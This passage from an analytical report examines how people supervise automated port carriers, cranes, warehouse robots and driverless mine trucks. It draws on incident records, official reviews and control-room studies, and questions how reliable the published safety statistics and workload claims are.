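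The failures that become public are probably a small share of the total. McKinsey, a consulting firm that surveyed more than 40 port managers, suppliers and academics in 2017, estimates that a normal automation project could produce 3,000 to 5,000 incident logs. Most are presumably about software problems that staff noticed during testing, and few probably involved a collision.

A port's own records can also be incomplete. *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson* (2024), a District Court of New Zealand judgment on the safety duties of a former chief executive of Auckland's port, quotes a 2019 internal report on load handling. The report describes its table of incidents and near misses as probably incomplete "due to lack of overall reporting". The port's attempt to use driverless carriers is unusually well documented in public records.

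### Auckland's driverless carriers

In 2016 Ports of Auckland, which the city council owns, decided to automate part of its Fergusson container terminal without closing it. The company bought 27 driverless straddle carriers, tall machines that drive over a container, lift it and stack it. They would work in the yard and load road trucks, while people kept driving ordinary carriers under the ship cranes. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a report for the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global federation of unions, describes what followed.

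The driverless carriers began serving ships in September 2020. In early November the port took them offline for an urgent software fix, and later that month one of them crashed. Matt Ball, a spokesman for the port, told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that "the system became overloaded, instead of turning left it went straight ahead". The roughly 70-tonne carrier went over a low wall and hit a container before its safety systems stopped it. Ball didn't explain why an overloaded system let the carrier keep moving. The dozer at Wilpinjong also stopped itself only after hitting something.

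The port halted all 27 carriers, notified the workplace regulator and updated the software. Ball said the port might expect such a crash from a system still in testing, although by then the system had been serving ships for two months. Stopping the carriers slowed the loading of road trucks a little but sped up work on the ship side, because workers could concentrate on one ship at a time.

In February 2021, the Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021) published a photograph of a stack of containers that had tipped over and jammed under a driverless carrier's lifting frame. The union blamed the stacking software, which it said had allowed 40-foot containers on top of 20-foot ones.

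At about 3 AM on 17 June 2021, a software fault caused a driverless carrier at Ports of Auckland to knock the container it was carrying into a stacked one, according to Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*. The port suspended automated work, moved more of its cargo to manually driven carriers and kept a smaller area for tests. It planned to restart fully in March 2022 but never did. In June 2022, when the driverless carriers had served only about 120 ships in two years, a new board cancelled the project and wrote off NZ$65 million.

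### What the supervisors could have done

The company attributed both crashes to software. A later review by Mark Binns, an infrastructure specialist appointed by the port's board, found that the software contract lacked adequate performance guarantees and left the port with the risk that the software would not work with its existing systems, the NZ Herald reported. Binns considered the failure to analyse IT risks the most serious shortcoming of the business case, according to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022). He also found that the acceptance tests had been made easier to pass, but he could not establish why.

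The port's public accounts of the two crashes don't mention a supervisor, so we don't know whether anybody was watching either carrier, how many others that person had to watch, or whether the screen showed the missed turn. Without the carrier's speed and its distance from the wall, we also can't tell whether a supervisor who noticed immediately could have stopped it.

The two official reviews had other purposes. Binns examined governance, procurement and delivery, according to DCN, an Australian shipping publication. The earlier review, *POAL independent health and safety review* (2021), was by CHASNZ, a construction safety charity that the council had nominated after two deaths at the port. CHASNZ finished in March 2021, before the second crash, and did not investigate particular incidents. It recommended that human-factors specialists review several operations, including the port's control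 rooms. Any findings from such a review don't seem to be public.

New Zealand's regulator, also called WorkSafe, was investigating the November crash at the time but doesn't seem to have published any findings. It has published details about the port's manually driven carriers, because one tipped over in 2018 and killed its driver. According to WorkSafe's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality*, an alarm sounded whenever a driver cornered too fast. The port was receiving reports of frequent alarms but didn't act on them. Comparable information about the driverless carriers would show what alerts reached the control room before each crash and what people did about them.

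### Union and company accounts

The Maritime Union of New Zealand and the company agree on most of the events, but they agree less on how dangerous the carriers were. In *Automation project at Ports of Auckland requires intervention* (2021), the union describes the June crash much as the company did and says managers were right to stop the carriers.

The company relied on a geofence, a software boundary meant to stop carriers from leaving their enclosure. In November 2020 Ball said the geofence ran on a different system from the one that drove the carriers, and that the port had tested it more thoroughly. After the June crash the company again said the geofence had kept everyone safe, but it suspended automated work because, it said, a repeat of the crash could put people at risk. It didn't publicly explain the risk. One possibility is that a carrier could knock a container off a stack and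 the container could land outside the geofence.

CHASNZ gives the union's side some support. Its reviewers were impressed by the project's approach, but found that the project team was "unable to make a robust safety case" for the carriers. The port's failure to show that the system was safe enough doesn't prove that it was dangerous. Phil Goff, Auckland's mayor at the time, went further, calling the carriers' behaviour "life-threatening". But nobody was hurt in either crash, and none of the published accounts places anyone near the carriers.

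Workers also described smaller faults. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked with the driverless carriers, told Haworth and Smith's team about "unprogrammed movements in the machines" and called the testing insufficient. Others said they were afraid to work near the carriers. Binns's finding about the acceptance tests makes the complaint about testing more credible. But it is hard to tell from the workers' accounts how often the carriers moved unexpectedly. The port could have shown this by publishing its logs.

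Haworth and Smith's broader claims about safety should be treated with more caution. They link three deaths at the port to the project, but acknowledge that driverless machines did not directly cause any of them. They argue that managers pushed the drivers of manual carriers to work faster when the driverless ones fell behind. That cannot explain the 2018 death, because the driverless carriers did not serve ships until 2020. But construction for the project had already reduced the terminal's capacity by 2018, so the project may have added to the pressure on drivers. In the 2024 case, prosecutors argued that automation had distracted the chief executive from safety, but the judge found it unnecessary to decide the point.

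The former chair and chief executive blamed the project's failure on the pandemic and the attitude of workers, while Binns blamed the port's management and board. Roger Gray, the chief executive who took over and ended the project, blamed unstable software that could not run at the speed the port needed. Gray had not chosen the system, so he had less reason to defend it than his predecessor, and his explanation fits the two crashes and the long periods offline.

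### How often cranes call for help

Nobody has published how often Auckland's carriers needed a person's help. Forecasts of this rate differed widely at Port Botany in Sydney, where Patrick Terminals was preparing in 2020 to use automated cranes at its new rail yard. DCN reported a prediction that 1% to 3% of the work would need a person, but said union sources expected ten times as much. The Maritime Union of Australia called on Patrick to suspend the launch.

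The staffing example assumes that a group of cranes makes 300 moves an hour and each call for help takes two minutes. These numbers are hypothetical and don't come from Port Botany. The last column of the table shows the same calls at five minutes each.

| Moves that need a person | Calls an hour | Work an hour, 2-minute calls | Work an hour, 5-minute calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
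| 3% | 9 | 18 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 30 | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 30% | 90 | 180 minutes | 450 minutes |

At the predicted rates, the calls take 6 to 18 minutes an hour, which one supervisor can easily handle. At the rates the union sources expected, they take 60 to 180 minutes an hour, which would keep one to three supervisors constantly busy. Keeping each supervisor below the 70% limit from the queueing examples would take two to five people.

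One supervisor reaches that limit at 21 two-minute calls an hour, or 7% of the 300 moves in the example. The 25 cranes per person claimed by ABB, a supplier, would also make 300 moves an hour if each crane made 12. One person could supervise them if 3% of moves needed help, but not if 10% did. A ratio like ABB's is therefore hard to judge unless the supplier also gives the call rate.

The reported exception rate also depends on what the terminal counts as a call. Terminals where a person guides each container onto a road truck may treat this as normal work rather than an exception. If half of the 300 moves an hour served trucks and each took a supervisor 30 seconds, those moves alone would take 75 minutes of work an hour. A terminal could truthfully report an exception rate of 1% and still need two supervisors for the trucks.

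Patrick responded that the union was trying to distract managers from an important project. It said that terminals in Asia, Europe and North America already used the same technology, and that it had spent more than 2,800 person-hours on consultation and risk assessment. None of this shows how often the cranes would need help. Patrick could have cited the rates at those other terminals, if it had them. The union sources' figure is no better supported, since DCN doesn't report any calculation behind it.

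Neither side seems to have published a measured rate since. McKinsey's survey offers only indirect evidence that calls for help are a widespread problem. McKinsey ranks handling exceptions fourth among the main barriers to port automation, but reports that many ports find exceptions the greatest single challenge in raising productivity. More than 60% of the port operators surveyed agreed that a large number of exceptions probably meant a port had automated its manual processes in the wrong way. According to McKinsey, such ports typically automate a process without simplifying it first.

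The respondents also thought that automated ports were 7% to 15% less productive than conventional ones, although safer. Waiting for a supervisor could account for some of the lost productivity, because a ship crane may have to stop if the carrier it needs is stuck. But the survey collected opinions, and its respondents also blamed staff shortages and poor data. It dates from 2017, before many of today's automated terminals opened. A terminal's software could probably report the number of calls to supervisors per thousand moves and the average time to resolve them, which would be much stronger evidence.

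### Piecing a problem together

Two minutes may be too short for many calls, because each extra program a supervisor has to search makes the call longer. Saanen and Shirzad, who worked at TBA, a Dutch terminal consultancy and software supplier, argue that scattered information makes the supervisor's job too complex to do effectively, and that dealing with exceptions takes "mastermind skills".

As the table shows, if piecing the problem together lengthens the average call from two minutes to five, calls at a 3% rate would take up 45 minutes of each hour instead of 18, keeping one supervisor busy 75% of the time. A terminal that underestimates the length of calls could therefore be short of staff even if it predicts their number correctly.

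TBA had a commercial interest in criticising existing control systems, but McKinsey describes a similar problem. It found that most terminals' IT was still fragmented and that, without shared data, staff struggled to monitor equipment and diagnose problems quickly. Auckland's project combined equipment and software from several vendors, so it would have been a good place to study how fragmented IT affects supervisors. But its published reviews deal with integration mainly as a financial and management risk.

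### A warehouse fire that the detectors missed

Records from warehouses are even scarcer. The best-documented case is a fire in February 2019 at a warehouse in Andover run by Ocado, a British online grocer. The fire burned for four days, and the warehouse was a total loss. Hundreds of robots there drove across the top of a grid and lifted out crates of groceries. The grid was about six metres high, and Ocado hadn't designed it for people to enter.

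The Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the first hour of the fire, partly from Ocado's camera footage. At 1:41 AM an electrical arc during charging set a robot alight. The warehouse's air-sampling system, meant to detect fires early, didn't detect this one as designed. An engineer saw the fire at 2:15 AM.

The engineers tried to put the fire out themselves and didn't call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26 AM, but staff switched them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When staff realised the fire was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the emergency number, about an hour after the fire had started.

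The detection system gave staff no early warning, and as far as these findings show, they didn't ignore an alarm. They depended on somebody seeing the flames, much as the people at the mine with the wrong drill boundary depended on workers seeing the drill. Their mistake was in the handoff that followed. They took control of the sprinklers while these were responding to the fire automatically, which stopped the water, and nothing replaced it for five minutes.

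The authority doesn't explain why they did this. They may have thought the fire was out, since they turned the sprinklers back on once they knew it wasn't. It's also unclear what a supervisor could see on a screen. A robot that catches fire while charging might show up as a charging fault or stop communicating, and either could look like the routine faults supervisors see every night. The authority doesn't say whether the software reported anything unusual between 1:41 and 2:15.

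The authority had an interest in the case because it used the findings to reaffirm its support for sprinklers. Blaming the five-minute sprinkler shutdown helps explain why a building with sprinklers still burned down. The timeline seems reliable, though, and includes the failure of a detection system that the authority had no obvious reason to criticise. The Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a follow-up two months later, again named the late call and the sprinkler shutdown as contributory factors. It concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building, given how the fire had grown.

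Keeping people off the grid also made the fire harder to fight. Neil Odin, the county's chief fire officer, said the building was "not meant for humans", according to Retail Week. A union official said the grid had deep gaps that firefighters could have fallen into in the smoke. An exclusion zone protects people during normal operation, but someone may have to enter it after a failure, and Andover's grid had no safe way in.

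Accounts differ on whether the robots had stopped. *Ocado's First Fully Automated Distribution Center Destroyed by Fire* (NH, 2019) reports that an unnamed firefighter told The Times that crews had to dodge moving robots, while Ocado said that the system would have cut the robots' power once the fire alarm went off. Ocado's statement describes how the system should behave, so it doesn't disprove the firefighter's account of what happened that night. The fire authority's two reports don't mention moving robots. Anyone sent into a robot area needs to know whether an alarm has actually stopped the machines.

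Ocado later added smoke detectors and heat sensors at its other warehouses and removed the plastic lids that had helped the fire to start, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019). The detectors and sensors should alert staff to a fire sooner, but the changes don't establish who may switch off the sprinklers or what that person must check first.

### The robot collision at Erith

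On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at another of Ocado's robotic warehouses, in Erith, south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that three robots had collided on the grid. About 800 staff left before firefighters arrived, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade sent around 100 firefighters and had the fire under control more than 13 hours after the first call. Nobody was hurt.

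Ocado says that staff followed the correct protocols and the sprinklers worked. The damage covered less than 1% of the grid, and the warehouse was operating again two days later. The company partly credits fire protection it added after its 2019 safety review. That is plausible, but two fires are too few to test it. The Erith fire also started around midday in a building with hundreds of people inside, so someone may have noticed it sooner.

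The statement doesn't explain why the robots collided. The central software could have been at fault, because Erith's robots don't steer around each other on their own. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes a single system that plans the movements of more than 1,700 robots on each grid. But a robot with a broken wheel or a lost connection could also have stopped unexpectedly. A supervisor might have been able to clear a stopped robot's path in time, whereas a planning error might have given no warning. The fire brigade's page, last updated the next morning, lists the cause as under investigation, so the account of a collision relies on Ocado's statement.

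### People on the robot floor

Everyday handoffs in warehouses are even harder to study. Mistakes like those at Jimblebar, where drivers forgot to lock an area, probably happen in warehouses that use robots too, but there seems to be no public series of cases describing them, or any log of how often supervisors help robots remotely.

Without such a log, a supplier's claim about how many robots one person can supervise is as hard to check as the claims for cranes. On a grid with 1,700 robots, one call per robot every 1,000 hours would mean fewer than two calls an hour, while one every 100 hours would mean 17. If each of those 17 calls required closing part of the grid for ten minutes while a field worker went in, an average of nearly three parts would be closed at any time, and the supervisor would have to remember who was in each.

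## What the incident counts show

Mining has enough published incidents to count, unlike ports and warehouses. The most useful public set is the Western Australian regulator's short incident summaries. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 about driverless haul trucks and eight about driverless drill rigs.

In 18 of the 53 incidents, a manually driven vehicle, such as a water cart or grader, crossed the path that a driverless truck was about to take. The truck braked, but in seven cases the two still collided. Ten summaries describe trucks losing traction on wet roads, and in two of those the truck hit another driverless truck. In ten more, a mechanical or electrical part failed. The remaining 15 include a lightning strike that made a tyre explode and three of the four restart cases described earlier (the fourth, at Goonyella, was in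 Queensland).

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put the 18 crossings under loss of situation awareness, meaning that of the person driving the other vehicle. None of their main groups is about the supervisor. They count the 2014 water-cart collision among the 18, even though the control room had sent the truck round an unmarked loop. The wet-road incidents may also involve the control room, since supervisors can slow the trucks.

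Nobody can calculate an incident rate from the 53 summaries, because they don't include the hours the trucks ran, and the state's driverless fleet grew greatly over those 11 years. The summaries also leave out most incidents. One mine's database contains 432 driverless-truck incidents from five years, about eight times as many as the public summaries for the whole state.

### 998 incidents at one mine

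In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (*World Safety Journal*, 2022), Pascoe, McGough and Jansz used that database to study a Western Australian mine as it switched from manually driven to driverless trucks (BHP's Jimblebar, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick). Pascoe and colleagues coded 1,223 incident reports from the financial years 2014 to 2018 and found 998 that involved a haul truck, 566 of them about manual trucks and 432 about driverless ones. The manual trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and the driverless trucks 866, about 11% fewer.

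Other researchers cite the same study for a much larger improvement. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the mine's incident rate fell from 590 to 51 per million hours. The 2024 white paper cites this fall of "more than 90%" as evidence that driverless trucks have a much lower collision risk. The figure comes from a chart of yearly rates for both fleets combined.

| Financial year | Incidents per million hours, both fleets |
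|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

The 11% figure is the difference between the two fleets, while the 91% figure is the fall from the mine's first year to its last. Both could be right if, for example, manual and driverless trucks both became much safer over the period. But replacing manual trucks with driverless ones could not by itself explain a 91% fall. At the average rates, a mine that switched its whole fleet at once would go from 968 incidents per million hours to 866.

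The two sets of figures also contradict each other. The paper gives a five-year average of 921 for both fleets together, which is higher than any year in the chart, but an average can't exceed the highest year. The chart and the averages therefore can't be based on the same incidents and hours, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The rate fell by only 8% from 2014 to 2017, then by nine-tenths the following year. The mine may have started recording hours differently in 2018, but that is a guess. Until somebody publishes the yearly counts and hours, the 90% figure is poor evidence of how much safer driverless trucks are.

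The paper's averages are consistent with one another. At 968 incidents per million hours, 566 incidents imply about 585,000 hours of manual driving, and the same calculation gives about 499,000 driverless hours. Combining the two fleets gives 921 incidents per million hours, which matches the paper's figure. These hours can be used to calculate rates for particular kinds of incident.

| Incidents per million hours | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
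|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
| Everything except injuries | 735 | 860 |
| Everything except lane breaches and proximity detections | 968 | 214 |

Injuries almost disappeared. Many of the manual drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders or necks on rough roads, during long hours in the seat or when heavy loads were dropped into the tray, and these injuries can't happen when nobody is in the cab. Contact with other machines fell by about 70%, although the paper defines this category slightly differently for the two fleets.

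But when injuries are left out, the driverless trucks had the higher rate. Three-quarters of their incidents were lane breaches, in which a truck drifted out of its assigned path, or proximity detections, in which the system detected a possible collision. Without those two categories, the driverless rate drops to 214. The driverless fleet looks slightly worse than the manual one or far better, depending mostly on whether a truck sliding out of its lane on an empty road counts as an incident.

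### How incidents get recorded

Software defines a driverless truck's lane exactly, so the mine can easily detect when the truck leaves it. A driver who drifts half a metre may not notice, and has little reason to report it. Pascoe and colleagues don't state how many of the lane breaches came from automatic logs, but this difference in detection and reporting probably inflates the driverless count.

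Replays from the driverless truck revealed the near miss of January 2018, which the light vehicle's driver hadn't reported. If two manually driven vehicles had passed each other that closely and neither driver had reported it, there would be no record.

The way staff classify incidents also reduces the driverless count. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the database for health and safety incidents, they couldn't find some haul truck incidents that they already knew about. Staff had filed many of the driverless ones under "financial" instead of "safety". That is understandable when an empty truck slides into a bank of earth and only the truck is damaged, but the same slide could kill someone in a light vehicle. A search for safety incidents alone would have made the driverless trucks look safer than they were.

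The researchers add that staff may not have reported every incident, that other people might have coded the reports differently, and that the study covered one mine with one product. They recommend treating the rates as an indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure.

Severity is also hard to measure. Deaths matter most but are too rare to compare. Pascoe and colleagues cite an official figure of five fatal haul truck incidents in all of Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Researchers therefore count near misses, which are useful only if they resemble fatal accidents. Counting the times a truck brakes for a tumbleweed and slides out of its lane may help very little in estimating the risk that a truck will run over a field worker.

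### The companies' own comparisons

Rio Tinto's own figures suggest a much bigger difference than the Jimblebar averages do. The company told a 2023 forum on collision avoidance that its driverless sites had 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours and its manual sites had 2.76, about ten times as many. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to automation, such as road design or training.

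The definition of a near miss matters even more. At Jimblebar, proximity detections alone came to about 271 per million driverless hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate for near misses. The two companies' trucks can't differ that much in safety, so Rio Tinto must be counting only a small fraction of events like those recorded at Jimblebar, presumably the most serious. If both kinds of Rio Tinto site apply the same threshold, comparing them may still be fair, but the company's rate can't be compared with anyone else's.

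The rate is probably also based on few events. Komatsu's driverless trucks at Rio Tinto had run 8.9 million hours, according to figures in Mining & Quarry World. Over that time, a rate of 0.27 per million hours means two or three near misses, and one or two more would change the rate considerably. At the manual rate, there would have been about 25 near misses over the same number of hours, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

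BHP said in 2022 that Jimblebar's driverless trucks had 75% fewer collisions than its mines without driverless trucks. That is close to the 70% reduction in contact with other machines calculated above, though BHP compared different mines rather than two fleets at one mine. BHP also reported that events with the potential to kill fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore mines between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, and credited automation with part of this. The companies' records make it likely that driverless trucks collide with other machines much less often than manual ones. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, and no outside body seems to have checked it.

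### Counts since 2021

More recent official figures are less useful here because they cover mining as a whole. WorkSafe Western Australia (2026) reports 5.8 injuries per million hours worked in the state's mines for January to March 2025, down from 6.7 in the previous quarter. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) covers traffic and vehicle interaction, but it groups its lessons under headings such as light vehicles, haulage vehicles and mobile plant, which don't separate driverless trucks from manual ones.

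Injury rates per hour worked can also mislead when a mine automates, because driverless trucks remove drivers' hours from the denominator. Suppose a mine has six injuries in a million hours worked. Driverless trucks then eliminate 200,000 hours of driving and one injury. The mine now has five injuries in 800,000 hours, so its rate has risen from 6 to 6.25 per million hours even though fewer people were hurt.

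Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses reported in the United States between 2010 and 2020. A word search found 76 that seemed to involve automation, but none involved automated mining machines. Most of the 76 involved automatic doors, conveyors and palletisers. Typically, somebody had bumped a control and switched the equipment between manual and automatic, or didn't know which mode it was in. These mode errors happened around quite simple machines, and some broke people's arms and legs. A regulator whose database has no category for mode errors can find them only by searching the text of the reports.

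Fleet sizes are easier to find than incident counts for Canada, Chile and China. For 2022, MINE Magazine reported 177 driverless trucks in Canada, 69 in China and 33 in Chile. Australia had about two-thirds of the world's total that year, and China now has about that share. British Columbia's weekly incident lists could provide a count for that province, but calculating a rate would also require the trucks' hours.

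The Chinese supplier CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public* (Nordqvist, 2026). If each vehicle ran 5,000 hours a year, the fleet would have about 7,400 incidents annually at Jimblebar's driverless rate, or two or three near misses at Rio Tinto's rate. A total from CiDi would therefore mean little unless the company also explained what it had counted.

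### Fewer incidents, but new kinds

An overall rate can fall while some kinds of incident appear for the first time. At Jimblebar, manual truck drivers failed to give way to other trucks 74 times. The driverless trucks had no incidents of this kind, because the software allocates each stretch of road to one truck at a time. But Pascoe and colleagues classified 139 of the 432 driverless incidents, or 32%, as coming from hazards that the manual fleet didn't have, and the rest as coming from changed forms of old hazards.

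Some of the incidents involved handoffs. Loss of communications accounted for 38 incidents, often because a truck braked as soon as it lost the network and slid out of its lane. Drivers also overtook stationary driverless trucks before anyone had taken control of them, even though these trucks can move off at any time and detect little to their sides.

In other cases, a person overrode a truck's correct detection. A truck reversing to tip its load would detect a windrow and stop. If nobody had surveyed the windrow into the virtual map, the technician would see nothing in the way, whereas a driver in the cab could have looked in the mirror. The technician might then override the detection, and the truck would reverse over the windrow.

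Counting handoff failures like these per truck hour makes them seem rarer than they are. At a hypothetical mine, driverless trucks run 300,000 hours a year, and field workers go out 200 times a year to recover a stopped truck. Once a year, a truck starts moving as somebody is about to board it, as happened in December 2019. That is 3.3 near misses per million truck hours, less than half a percent of Jimblebar's overall rate. But it is also one in every 200 recoveries, so a field worker who does 20 recoveries a year could expect one every ten years. A mine would have to count its handoffs to find this risk, and none of these sources gives that count.

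### Why a count can't measure a supervisor's awareness

The categories in the Jimblebar study show how incident counts can omit the supervisor's role. The most common hazard for manual trucks was the driver's lack of awareness, with 140 incidents, while for driverless trucks it was road conditions, with 116. A slide on a wet ramp would probably be counted under road conditions whether the supervisor had ignored a warning over the radio or nobody had given one. The study has an awareness category for driverless trucks, with 20 incidents, but it covers people driving other machines, and there is no equivalent for the control room.

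Even with better categories, a count would include only the lapses that led to an incident. A supervisor may lose track of ten trucks for five minutes while all ten run normally, and no report will mention it. Incidents also happen when a supervisor understands the situation perfectly but has no time to act.

Better machines can also hide worse supervision. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous situations develop at a mine each year, and the supervisors miss 10% of them. The trucks' own brakes prevent 90% of the accidents that would follow, which leaves ten. The mine then installs better sensors, which let the brakes prevent 98%, but the supervisors come to rely on the new system and miss 30% of the dangerous situations. Accidents fall to six a year, although the supervisors miss three times as many dangerous situations. The mine would report a 40% improvement, and its managers might reasonably decide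 that each supervisor could take on more trucks.

In simulators, SAGAT questions test what the supervisor believes, but incident databases rarely record it. To find out, researchers have to watch supervisors at work or ask them, as Pascoe did for *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis that compares the causes of incidents with mineworkers' own experiences of the system.

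## What observers and interviewers found in control rooms

Researchers have sat beside supervisors in mines and container terminals, interviewed them, and in one case done the job. Their studies cover ordinary shifts, including the many when nothing went wrong and nobody filed a report.

### The studies

Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, followed Australian mine control rooms for six years, some running driverless trucks and others directing trucks with drivers. She had helped a manufacturer set up its first driverless fleet in Australia. Six years later she returned to that fleet's control room, which was by then in a city, and worked there as a controller for five months.

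Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, asked workers at one mine how driverless trucks had changed their jobs, but only some of them worked in the control room. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, a World Mining Congress paper by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, describes an underground mine that began automating its loaders in 2022.

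The fullest account of ports is in Karvonen's 2019 Finnish dissertation, *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*. It reprints a study in which Karvonen, Hanna Koskinen and Jaakko Haggrén compared crane drivers in cabs with remote supervisors.

| Study | Sites | People | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirgwin | Seven control rooms, four companies | More than 100, including 50 controllers | Observation, informal interviews, five months in the job |
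| Pascoe | One mine in Western Australia | 25 of about 450 workers | Interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, 2018–2019 |
| Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues | One underground mine in Australia | Ten, including five supervisors | Interviews and three days of observation, 2024 |
| Karvonen | Two container terminals | Six crane drivers, five remote supervisors, one maintenance operator | Interviews of about 90 minutes and observation, within one week |

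An observer can see that a supervisor is on the phone when a radio call comes in, and an interviewer can ask why an alarm didn't register. Incident databases rarely record these details. But none of these researchers counted how many events supervisors should have noticed and how many they missed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their work. They also visited few sites and needed the companies' permission. A company with a chaotic control room has little reason to let researchers in, so conditions elsewhere may be worse.

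Visitors can also miss problems in front of them. Chirgwin at first found the control rooms orderly, and she writes that true observation began only when she was doing the job herself. Three days beside a supervisor could therefore leave too favourable an impression. Chirgwin declares that she was employed at the control rooms she observed, which may have biased her own account, because someone who has done a demanding job may be inclined to see it as undervalued.

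### Why supervisors got busier

Several supervisors who had run both manned and driverless truck fleets told Chirgwin that they had expected automation to make their work easier, but their workload had gone up. The controller with 25 trucks and a builder, whom Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote from Pascoe's doctoral research, gave one reason. In a manned mine, 40 truck drivers could think for themselves, but now the control room planned all the work, and "it doesn't stop; it's relentless".

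Pascoe lists the work that driverless trucks still leave to people, such as building the virtual map, clearing objects that a truck has detected, and calling trucks in to be loaded. A detected object may be spilled rock, an animal, or an unsurveyed road divider. A driver might steer round it in seconds without telling anyone, but a driverless truck waits for a person to clear it, so one of the many small decisions that drivers used to make alone becomes a handoff.

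Chirgwin found that many of the tasks were the same for driverless and manned fleets, but supervisors of driverless fleets did them more often. A new task came up every few minutes, often before the last one was finished. Companies also gave the control room jobs that had little to do with running trucks, such as monitoring creek levels. All the controllers she interviewed had to write reports on what happened during the shift and justify their actions, although the fleet software could record much of this automatically.

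Chirgwin combined responsibility charts from all seven control rooms to see how companies divided the work. Controllers were responsible for 52 of the 232 tasks, three times as many as the role with the next most. The count shows how much companies expect of one job, but it is a poor measure of workload because a task that comes up once a month counts as much as answering the radio.

Two changes other than automation could each have increased the controllers' workload. Over the six years, the driverless fleet that Chirgwin returned to had grown, and the company had combined its manned and driverless operations, so the same controllers ran both.

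The loader supervisors whom Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the work had become harder. One found the mental workload much the same as in manual operation. Another found it higher in the control room, because concentrating was difficult after long periods of monitoring. A third pointed out that conditions underground had also created pressure. The number of drivers each supervisor replaces may explain the difference between trucks and loaders. A truck supervisor takes over decisions from about two dozen drivers, while the loader supervisors at this mine ran three machines at most.

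Truck supervisors also can't choose when work arrives, and several problems can come at once. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that building the virtual map needs sustained concentration, but even routine requests for site access interrupt it. Requests reach the control room by radio, by phone and in person, and someone calling on one channel can't tell that the supervisor is busy on another. An interruption halfway through changing a boundary could easily cause an error like the one that let a drill cross a line of cones in 2018, although the published summary doesn't explain how that error happened.

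### Shifts without breaks

Controllers' shifts averaged 12 hours. Chirgwin reports that it was not uncommon for controllers to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and that some went the entire shift. Several fell asleep at their desks, although they had sleep pods. Breaks seemed better in city control centres, but many controllers there travelled more than half an hour home, and most had to drive.

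Often nobody was available to cover a supervisor's break. When a colleague covered, the supervisor generally came back early. The earlier example of one supervisor with 25 trucks suggests why. A colleague covering a half-hour break would have 50 trucks, which would make 12 or 13 calls. At three minutes each, the calls would take about 37 minutes, so the supervisor could expect to return to a queue, and the colleague's own trucks would also wait longer.

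In queue models, somebody is always ready to answer, and most laboratory sessions end long before the sixth hour. A sleeping supervisor cannot notice a machine that fails silently, and will answer a call for help only if it wakes them. Chirgwin doesn't report how often she saw controllers asleep, whether their trucks were driverless, or whether anything went wrong as a result. If nothing did, the sleeping probably wouldn't appear in an incident database.

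Of the 50 controllers Chirgwin interviewed, 38 reported health problems, including migraines, sleep deprivation and weight gain. She suggests that missed breaks, skipped meals and shift work may have contributed, but says her study doesn't establish a direct link. Comparing them with people who work the same shifts outside the control room would help separate the effects of the job from those of the hours. Most of the controllers still said they liked the work.

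More controllers would make breaks easier to arrange, but mines have trouble finding and keeping them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a shortage of controllers leads to high workloads, which burn people out and deepen the shortage. Chirgwin found that companies often wouldn't release controllers for training courses because they didn't want to lose production. Experienced controllers of manned fleets often waited two or three months for any training from the system's manufacturer.

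### Alarms at Northparkes

The Northparkes mine is the clearest example of a control room that changed its practices after problems like these. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues draw on a case study of how the mine introduced semi-autonomous loaders, including supervisors' own accounts. The study presents Northparkes as a success. Other mines gave up on automated loaders or needed several attempts, so Northparkes' experience may be better than average.

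Management let the production crews decide many of the details, including the choice of three loaders per person instead of a more tiring four. The crews based this choice on their experience of real shifts, which is an advantage over a half-hour experiment. But it is one mine's judgement about one kind of machine, and the supervisors had to fill every bucket by teleoperation, so the limit might be different for a fleet that needs less manual work.

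A supervisor at the Northparkes mine missed a critical alarm because of trivial ones. Many of the trivial alarms had helped engineers set up the system but were irrelevant in everyday work. Supervisors became habituated to them, paying little attention because the alarms had nearly always been harmless. The mine cut the number of alarms.

Even a conscientious supervisor can start acknowledging alarms without reading them. Suppose that supervisors at a mine acknowledge 200 trivial alarms a shift and that a critical one appears once every 20 shifts. Only about one alarm in 4,000 then matters, so clicking without reading is almost always harmless. If the mine removes nine-tenths of the trivial alarms, about one in 400 matters. The critical alarm is still rare, but the supervisor has about 20 messages to read each shift instead of 200.

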